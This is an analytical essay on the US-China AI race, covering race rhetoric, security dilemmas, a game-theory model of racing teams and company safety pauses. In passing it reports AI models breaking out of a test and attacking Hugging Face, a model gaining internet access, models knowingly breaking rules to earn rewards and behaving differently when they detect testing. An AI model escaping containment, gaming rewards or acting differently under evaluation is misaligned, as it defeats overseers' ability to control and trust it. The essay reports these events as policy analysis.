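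The strongest statement appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November. *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance*, an essay signed "Qing Yuan", warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, and *Qiushi*'s website ran it again on 27 November.

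The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after mentions of fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan's remedies include firm safety limits, room for industry to experiment, and international projects that start with uncontroversial matters such as disaster relief, but not slowing AI down. Qing Yuan also criticizes export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked the software platform Hugging Face, a commentary on the same site called loss of control a real risk but said that refusing to develop AI was no answer. It blamed the American preference for markets over safety.

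Specialists disagree about how much the people who build and regulate AI share these worries. Graylin found in July that regulators still thought mainly about censorship and information security, and that companies treated safety as obeying the rules. Triolo left the same conference convinced that official thinking had changed a great deal, and described a growing network of Chinese institutes that test advanced models. Both could be right, since an idea can appear in Xi's speeches and spread through research institutes well before companies act on it.

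None of this rules out a race. A government that wanted superintelligence first would also want to control it, and Chinese rules mostly govern products that reach the public. Baidu had to wait months for permission to release its chatbot in 2023, but it was free to train a better one while it waited.

### Could the public evidence be misleading?

Xi has a reason to sound peaceful, since declaring a race would strengthen American support for export controls. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), the newsletter's founder, Jordan Schneider, compares Xi's Shanghai speech with his 2017 speech at Davos. Xi presented himself at Davos as a defender of open trade, and China later used economic pressure against South Korea, Japan and Australia. Kristy Loke, another of Graylin's co-authors, takes the Shanghai speech more seriously. She sees years of policy behind its emphasis on openness,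 and thinks the speech implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. The open release of Chinese models supports her reading so far, but companies can stop these releases at any time.

China has also kept enormous projects secret. Irene Zhang, Schneider's colleague, cites "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite, and the hidden industrial cities that Mao built in the interior. She thinks an AI programme might be easier to hide, because satellite pictures do not show which chips are inside a building or how heavily they are used. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, for example, has a fourfold range.

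The history of China's first atomic bomb is also somewhat reassuring, because it shows that a large secret project can be detected even when outsiders get its details wrong. American officials saw the test site in satellite images and announced in September 1964 that a test might be near. China exploded the bomb in October. The officials had expected it to use plutonium, but it used uranium.

How much reassurance to take from finding nothing depends on the size of the programme one has in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a secret programme was 20% before anyone looked. If a small programme would escape notice 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 18%:

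(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

If a very large programme would escape notice only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives about 5%. So China may well have small secret projects, and the public record provides almost no evidence about them.

A programme large enough to beat the American companies would be much harder to conceal, because China is short of chips. Matching Colossus 2, the data centre in Tennessee, would take about a year and a half of Huawei's entire chip production at the 2026 rate, and Chinese companies would notice if those chips disappeared. The programme would also be hard to hide in foreign data centres, because foreigners own them. Zhang adds that China has few star researchers and that they know one another, so the state would probably have to absorb part of an existing company.

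### Has the Party woken up to AGI?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the CCP would "wake up" as AI began to automate software engineering, revenues grew rapidly, companies reached $10 trillion valuations and built trillion-dollar clusters, and more people came to believe that AGI was near. He allowed that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might fear AI enough to stifle it with regulation, but he didn't think the United States should count on either.

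Some of those triggers have occurred. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, though nobody has yet built a trillion-dollar cluster. Chinese leaders are giving AI much more attention than they did in 2024. Xi gave the main speech at the Shanghai conference for the first time in its nine-year history, and the Party's theory journal has discussed an intelligence explosion. The "extraordinary efforts" to compete that Aschenbrenner expected next have not visibly begun. He gave no date for them, so his prediction could still come true, but their absence counts against treating them as a fact in 2026.

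He also expected that any government that took the dangers seriously would see the military advantage at the same time. The *Qiushi* essay treats an intelligence explosion only as a danger. Party theorists may not have recognized the military advantage yet, or they may be keeping it out of print.

The Chinese government could change its policy quickly. It abandoned zero-COVID within weeks in late 2022, and it already has a stake in DeepSeek and influence over who gets domestic chips. But a new policy would not produce more chips, and a programme that began in 2027 would start with far less computing power than the Americans have.

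The Chinese state could get superintelligence more quickly by waiting for a private company to come close and then taking control. In July, ChinaTalk's writers considered a similar case: what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. Three of them put the chance that the state would keep the model's full abilities for itself at between 10% and 20%, and Zhang put it at 45%. If she is right, the companies' ambitions matter more to the case for racing than the lack of a state programme does, because Beijing could take over their work.

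## Does talk of a race bring the race about?

China may not be racing to build superintelligence now, but it might start if Americans keep insisting that it is. Critics of the race framing, which describes American and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side must win, consider this one of its main dangers. Whether they are right depends on how Chinese leaders respond to American words and actions, and on what those leaders would have done anyway.

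### How fear could start a race

Suppose American officials announce that they intend to dominate AI so that nobody dominates them. Chinese officials cannot see that motive. They see data centres, chip restrictions and speeches about victory, which would look much the same whether the United States was preparing to defend itself or to attack. A wrong guess could be disastrous, so they put more money and chips into their own programme. American officials take this as proof that they were right about China, and speed up.

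Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state takes steps for its own safety, those steps make another state feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell which of the two a state is preparing for. Neighbours fear a fleet of bombers more than a coastal fort because the fort cannot move.

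AI is more like the bombers, because the same data centre can answer customers' questions or search foreign networks for weaknesses. The same companies also serve both civilian and military customers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how a country might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, notes that the Pentagon has awarded Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts similar to Anthropic's.

Aschenbrenner and Fearon's dispute over nuclear weapons is about whether AI would make attack easier. If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals would survive, China could come second and still deter an attack, so it would have less reason to panic. But a Chinese official who finds Aschenbrenner more convincing has a strong reason to race, even if Fearon is right.

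Neither government would know exactly how close the other was to superintelligence. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo warns that this uncertainty could lead either side to consider attacking the other's data centres. If Beijing thought that American companies were about to reach AGI with Taiwanese chips, he adds, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

All of this assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. If one side wants to expand regardless, reassurance only gives it more time. British restraint in the 1930s did not calm Hitler, and earlier rearmament might have deterred him. So a government has to work out which kind of rival it faces, and declaring a race makes that harder.

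Some invented numbers show why. Suppose American officials see a 30% chance that China is set on dominance, in which case it has a 90% chance of mobilising whatever they do. If China only wants safety, it has a 20% chance of mobilising when left alone, but an 80% chance once Washington has declared a race. If China mobilises without any American declaration, the chance that it is set on dominance rises to

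(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

If it mobilises after a declaration, the chance is only

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

After a declaration, the officials can therefore learn almost nothing from Chinese mobilisation, because a frightened China and an ambitious one would probably both mobilise. They risk forgetting their own declaration and acting as though the answer were 66%.

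### Who tells the story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has long worried that talk of a race could bring one about. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) examines the dangers of race rhetoric and looks for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation instead.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" compares the rhetoric of the AI race with the reality. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This conclusion is compatible with ordinary competition over chips, sales and weapons. It is also about who tells the story, so it does not establish what Beijing wants.

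"When the chips are down", a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in April 2026, traces the history of who used the story in American politics and which policies they wanted. Lu's account of the work in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, draws on advertisements, testimony to Congress, companies' policy proposals, political donations and officials' careers.

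In an early example from 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to the *New Yorker*. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Other companies used China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. In its 2025 submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal,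 including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in Anthropic's and Google's submissions.

Defence contractors, who wanted sales, also talked of a race. The Intercept (2019) reported that Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril was calling for a national AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War."

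Talk of a race can support opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States should win by denying China chips, and Nvidia says it should win by selling American technology to the world. Each recommendation suits the company that makes it. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Officials cannot easily check AI companies' claims because they rely on those companies to tell them what AI can do.

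This evidence shows that companies had a motive and an audience, but not that they changed the outcome. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 while contractors were lobbying for it, but rapid progress in AI and Russia's invasion of Ukraine could also explain the increase. Lu accepts that some people who tell the story believe it, and dates American fears to China's 2017 national AI plan, so those fears began as a reaction to something China had actually done.

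A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) thinks the race to AGI is real, but that it is mostly between American companies.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission turned talk of a race into its leading recommendation. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) asks Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the companies' supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

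One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked in the Commission's annual report for the basis of this claim. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in recommending that the United States build it. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. He later joined the State Department, where he organised Pax Silica.

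Lovely also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The Commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and also better than the sharpest minds at every task, which leaves it unclear what the project would have to build. These errors matter less than the missing evidence, since the Commission could get product names wrong and still be right about China. It did document that China wants to lead in AI, make its own chips and use AI in its armed forces, but those aims don't amount to a race to AGI.

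Lovely's own evidence about China is weaker. He points out that the 2017 plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the country's AI industry by 2030. He converts this to about $190 billion, which is below a $224 billion forecast for the American market that year. The target looks like ordinary industrial ambition, but a sales target would not reveal a secret military programme. Lovely does not claim to have shown that China isn't racing.

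Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI project, defended it on different grounds. He told Axios (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025) that Americans should expect China's progress to surprise them at any time and not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Three months later, he said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025).

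Rivals do sometimes surprise us, as the Soviet Union did in 1949 when it tested its first atomic bomb years before the CIA expected. But no evidence could count against Kuiken's assumption, because an impressive Chinese model would be taken as confirmation and a poor one as a sign that something better is hidden. Acting on the assumption also differs from insuring a house against fire, because it could make the danger more likely.

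The Commission has since described a different sort of rival. In *Two Loops* (2026), it worries that China will combine free AI models with data from its factories, an advantage that limits on training chips might not prevent. In August 2026 the Commission warned that China's use of data as a national asset could help it in the AI race, and Kuiken called for an American data strategy. The Chinese news site Guancha accused the Commission of hype, under a headline to the effect that the Americans had decided they must do the same as China.

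The month before, Kuiken had led the Commission's first visit to China in seven years, and he complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, explained that Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. The spiral requires people in China to pay attention to what the Commission says, and they do, even though Congress has not set up the project.

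### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have raced against exaggerated threats before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter. But in 1942 the German authorities decided they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and kept their project small. By the end of 1944 American investigators had learned from captured papers how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but the project continued.

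The Americans were racing Germany after it had largely dropped out. They worked in secret, and their talk of a race never led Germany to speed up. The Soviet Union did speed up, and the Americans' silence helped alert it. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies supplied details, and Stalin ordered an all-out programme after Hiroshima.

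In a reply that Lovely printed with his article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that the first AGI, like the first atomic bomb, would show every other country that it could be done. A country that got there a year ahead of a rival that had not been racing might then prompt that rival to start.

The "missile gap" comes closer to what critics fear. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By Lovely's figures, the Soviets had only four such missiles when the United States had dozens. Satellite photographs had exposed the mistake by late 1961, but Kennedy's government kept building and settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

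In 1962 the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its weakness, and after the crisis it built many more at home. The missile gap imagined in 1960 had become real by 1972, when the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers. The Soviet Union then had about 1,600 intercontinental missiles in place or under construction, against 1,054 American ones.

American fear was only one cause. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which helped Americans believe the missile gap was real. Backing down over Cuba also gave Soviet leaders a reason to want more missiles, regardless of what Americans had said in 1960.

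Satellites could count missile sites, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A false belief in an AI gap could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

### Did American pressure change Chinese policy?

To show that American talk has had a similar effect on China, critics would need to find a change in Chinese policy that followed the talk and that other events do not explain. The main events came in this order:

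| Date | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | | First national chip fund; "Made in China 2025" industrial plan |
| 2016–2017 | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the best human Go players | National AI plan |
| 2018 | Washington bans sales to the telecoms company ZTE | Xi tells officials to secure control of core AI technologies |
| Late 2022 | American chip controls in October, ChatGPT in November | |
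| Early 2023 | | State Council complains of "containment"; Politburo stresses general-purpose or general AI |
| November 2024 | Commission calls for an AGI project | |
| 2025 | Stargate announced; American AI Action Plan | Bank of China's AI programme; AI Plus targets |
| March 2026 | | Five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI |

China wanted technological independence long before Americans talked about an AI race. The Commission itself traces this aim to the atomic bomb project and the 863 research programme of 1986. Made in China 2025 set market-share targets in important industries, including 40% for mobile-phone chips.

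If American policy influenced China's, the October 2022 chip controls are the most likely cause, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later. Either could have prompted the Politburo's statement in April 2023. Commercial competition could have too, since Chinese companies were hurrying to build their own chatbots.

Chip policy is a cleaner test, because ChatGPT gave China a reason to want better models but no obvious reason to stop relying on foreign chips. By March 2023 Chinese leaders were citing American pressure as a reason for their policy. The State Council said that month that global competition and outside "containment" made it necessary to speed up technological self-reliance.

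China's chip spending also grew somewhat faster. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 300 billion, so the actual figure was about 44 billion, or 15%, higher. This comparison is rough because it covers only one fund and bases the trend on two rounds. It may also understate the American effect, since the second round came after Washington had already acted against ZTE and Huawei.

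*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American controls raised Chinese companies' costs and pushed them towards efficient models and better software. Phenomenal World (2025), a political-economy publication, judges that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as snowballing, and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

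American export controls probably sped up China's work on its own chips. But China was responding to a trade restriction, which would have hurt its companies even if no American had ever mentioned a race. Any country in its position would want its own chips, whether or not it cared about superintelligence.

There is much less evidence about the effect of talk. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Sacks recounts in Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it suggests that race talk could do harm even if it doesn't frighten the Politburo, by weakening people in China who want their government to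 be careful.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions general AI, but cautiously, and the progress of AI since ChatGPT explains the mention at least as well as American speeches do. The Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme, announced within days of Stargate, is also weak evidence of American influence, because a bank is unlikely to design something that large in a few days.

Many critics say both that talk of a race provokes China and that China is not racing to superintelligence. Americans have been talking about an AI race since about 2017, so if China still isn't racing, years of such talk have not yet caused it to. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

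Talk of a race may have failed to take hold because Chinese leaders did not take superintelligence seriously, or because Washington kept sending mixed signals. It allowed sales of H200 chips to China, for example, which a government that believed it was in a fight for survival would be unlikely to do. If either explanation is right, the past few years offer little reassurance. Chinese leaders may take American promises of dominance far more seriously than they did in 2017 once they believe in an intelligence explosion, and the *Qiushi* essay suggests some already do.

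Race talk has had clearer effects in the United States, where companies have used it to oppose regulation and win contracts. It can also lead people who opposed a race to join once one seems to be under way, and their joining makes the race seem more real to others. Triolo recalls that in 2017 Dario Amodei warned that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By 2024 he was proposing the entente.

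### Would it help to keep quiet?

Defenders of racing reply that a capable rival would act anyway. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will watch American AI closely because its own interests require it. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, describes the Chinese government as willing and able to mobilise resources for strategic technologies. Beijing can see American data centres from space and read companies' accounts, so the signs that Aschenbrenner expected to alert the CCP would be visible even if he had written nothing.

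The defenders are probably right that silence would not hide the technology, as Flyorov's letter to Stalin shows. But Chinese officials also have to judge how the United States intends to use it. In satellite images, a data centre that an American company built to sell software looks the same as one that the government means to use against China. If American leaders call AI a contest for dominance, Chinese officials have more reason to assume that the data centres are meant for use against them.

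The United States could build data centres and protect its secrets without saying that it wants to dominate anyone, and it could reassure rivals by visibly limiting how it uses AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that such limits would serve American interests, because a frightened rival might start a preventive war that would badly harm the United States. Restraint would do little to stop a China that was set on dominance, but the United States could drop the talk of dominance without giving up any chips.

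American politicians are not moving in that direction. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* that in June 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a Republican senator warned that China was eroding the American lead.

Aschenbrenner's plan would make it especially hard to prepare quietly. Congress cannot approve trillions of dollars without a public argument for spending it, and the most persuasive argument is that China must not win. Beijing would hear that argument years before the coalition was ready to offer it a deal.

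## Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years so that the United States can slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. This works only if the lead is longer than the delay and the people in charge choose to delay at that stage.

### The price of a six-month delay

A leader that "cashes in" part of its lead gives up time, whether it stops for six months or moves computers to alignment research. If progress in capabilities is proportional to computing power, moving half the computers to safety work for a year uses up as much of the lead as stopping for six months.

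A simple formula gives the lead that remains afterwards:

remaining lead = lead − (rival's speed × length of the pause)

Here the lead is the number of months the rival would need, at its usual pace, to reach the leader's present level. The rival's speed is 1 if it carries on as usual and 2 if its research goes twice as fast. For a six-month pause, the results in months are:

| Lead before the pause | Rival at half speed | Rival at usual speed | Rival at double speed |
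|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 21 | 18 | 12 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | −10 |

A 24-month lead easily covers the delay, but a lead of two or three months does not. Public estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about three to eight months. If China kept its usual pace, a six-month pause would therefore leave the United States between about two months ahead and three months behind.

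China's rate of progress might change during the pause. Part of that progress comes from distillation, so Chinese developers could slow down if American companies stopped releasing better models for them to learn from. But AI could also speed up Chinese research, as it already seems to be speeding up American research.

The best evidence of that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study internal data and interview about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

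The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and adds that METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Some of the earlier acceleration had other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures by April, and attributed this to reasoning models.

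If research moves twice as fast, a company that pauses for a month gives up what used to be two months of progress. If Chinese research sped up equally, a six-month American pause would use up a year of the lead, measured at the old pace. Each month of lead used would produce as much safety progress as before only if safety research also went twice as fast. That may not happen, because METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals, and judging whether a model will behave well in an untested situation is much harder.

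In a full intelligence explosion, how much ground the leader loses by pausing depends mainly on whether its rival begins its own explosion before the pause ends. Aschenbrenner expects research to go about ten times faster at that stage. If the leader reached it with a 24-month lead and paused for six months, China would still be working at the ordinary pace when the leader resumed. With a three-month lead, China would reach the same stage halfway through the pause. It could then make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress in the remaining three months, although its shortage of chips would probably slow it down.

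### A model of racing teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to work out how careful a team in a race can be. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first, so every precaution slows a team down.

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

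Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth at most s − Δ to the follower, because that is the highest chance that its AI would work. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

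The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. Its safety level is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1.

The model has no months in it, but one unit of capability can stand for the time that full precautions take. If they take 12 months, a three-month lead means Δ = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is:

| Lead | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 83% | 67% |
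| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months or more | 0% | 0% |

These are not forecasts, because the 12 months are invented and the model assumes risk falls steadily to zero as precautions increase. But the pattern supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-year lead is very different from a two-month one. With a short lead, even a team that fully understands the danger drops most of its precautions, because a more reckless team would otherwise win.

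Safety equals the lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), so halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. A follower that can live with losing has little reason to take a wild risk to win. If American leaders convince Beijing that losing would be intolerable, they leave themselves less room for safety, even if neither country's research speeds up.

Armstrong and colleagues did not model enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Some officials might come close to that preference. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

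In the model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also make disaster more likely. If the capabilities of two teams are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% when both teams know both capabilities and 50% when neither knows even its own. The risk is higher with full information because a leader cuts corners when it knows its rival is close, whereas teams without any information choose a middling level of safety.

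This partly supports Aschenbrenner's wish for secrecy, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust. Real governments may also assume the worst when they lack information. An official who believed, as commissioner Michael Kuiken did, that China's best work is hidden would never think the lead was large enough to spend on safety.

### What if nobody can control the winner's AI?

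In the model, any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Max Tegmark thinks the real problem is much harder. In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), he argued that people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, every country loses to it, including the one that builds it first.

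In the model, a lead would then help little. If full precautions take 20 years, a two-year lead at maximum enmity gives a safety level of 0.1, or a 90% chance of disaster.

Tegmark was pessimistic partly because most alignment work trained language models not to say harmful things, which might only teach a model to hide its aims. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, other programs and tools, and he thought research on controlling such combinations was still primitive. He challenged the companies to publish a plan, and said he would not believe any company that claimed to have a secret one. Even a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AI, so each company should want its rivals to have the plan too.

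That argument holds in the model whenever enmity is below 1, because a rival's success is then better than a disaster. In practice, a method for controlling an AI might also help a rival build a more capable one, which would give a company an honest reason to keep the method secret.

Tegmark's alternative is for every country to press ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs, such as designing medicines or driving cars. Developers of AGI would first have to prove that it was safe, much as makers of nuclear reactors must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in a million a year. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty. He also thinks AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

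Events since 2024 have given his worry some support. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly broke rules to earn rewards in training, and to others that could tell when researchers were testing them and sometimes behaved differently as a result. These failures show that control is imperfect at today's level of ability, but another year or two of work might still solve the problem.

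Aschenbrenner agrees that an uncontrolled superintelligence could be a catastrophe, but he thinks researchers can probably solve alignment. Much of his disagreement with Tegmark is therefore about how long a solution would take. A two-year lead could prevent a disaster if the solution takes a year, but if it takes twenty, no lead the United States could plausibly gain would be enough, and the country would have little reason to want to finish first.

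### Does racing damage safety research?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) grants much of the case for racing, including that AGI is coming soon and would give its owner a decisive advantage. It still concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, and its argument does not rely on control being impossible.

One of their arguments concerns capability restraint, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for the ability to stop, slow or steer AI development. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. A race makes much of this research less useful, because a developer that discovers a danger gets little benefit from the discovery if competition keeps it from stopping.

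A race also leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, a model that would have been the best available for eight months is the best for only four. Researchers then have half as long to study it and use it for safety work before a more capable model replaces it. The same happens at every later stage, so developers reach each new level of danger with less preparation.

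Alignment would not remove all the dangers either. An obedient AI could help a dictator, and a rival that feared defeat could start a war. People could also hand over decisions to AI one by one until they no longer ran their own institutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these problems need laws, public debate and political agreements, which AI can speed up only a little. A six-month pause might be enough to fix a fault in a model, but Congress often takes longer than that to pass a law.

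They add that winning the race might not give a country a decisive advantage, because it would have one only while people controlled its AI. A very rapid intelligence explosion could put the leader far ahead of its rivals, but that speed would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make a good counterargument, that safety research needs advanced AI. Researchers may learn more about superhuman systems from nearly superhuman models than from today's, and such models could do much of the research themselves. If a pause came too early, researchers would waste it working with weak tools. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea of saving the delay for the middle of the intelligence explosion. But that is also when the leader would give up the most progress by stopping and would most fear being overtaken.

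They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic, because holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

### Is a cautious leader safer than a careless one?

Supporters of racing reply that someone will build superintelligence, so it should be someone careful. Dario Amodei gives a version of this reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they understand its inner workings, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

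This is a fair answer to anyone who treats all developers as equally dangerous. But a careful developer may have to become less careful to win. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and a careless one has a 40% chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk of losing control is 25%.

Suppose the careful developer can raise its chance of winning to 80% by hurrying, but doing so doubles its own risk to 20%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%, barely lower than if it had not hurried. If its haste also frightens the careless developer into taking a 50% risk, the overall risk rises to 26%, which is higher than if it had not hurried.

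The reply is therefore strongest for a developer far enough ahead to win without rushing, and weak for one only a few months ahead, as the American companies seem to be.

### What have the companies done?

Aschenbrenner once worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was supposed to receive the kind of resources he has in mind. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never kept this promise. It disbanded the team in 2024. If a company will not reserve a fifth of its computing power for safety in ordinary times, it is hard to be confident that it would reserve more during an intelligence explosion.

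OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its most advanced training now ran without live internet access, and that a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

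So a leading company will interrupt valuable work for safety, even during a commercial race. But the two pauses together lasted about 25 days, a seventh of the delay Aschenbrenner suggested, and the August one covered only part of the training. In September, OpenAI also had an obvious fault to fix. The pause in Aschenbrenner's plan might have to begin before anything had visibly gone wrong, and nobody could say in advance when the safety work would be finished.

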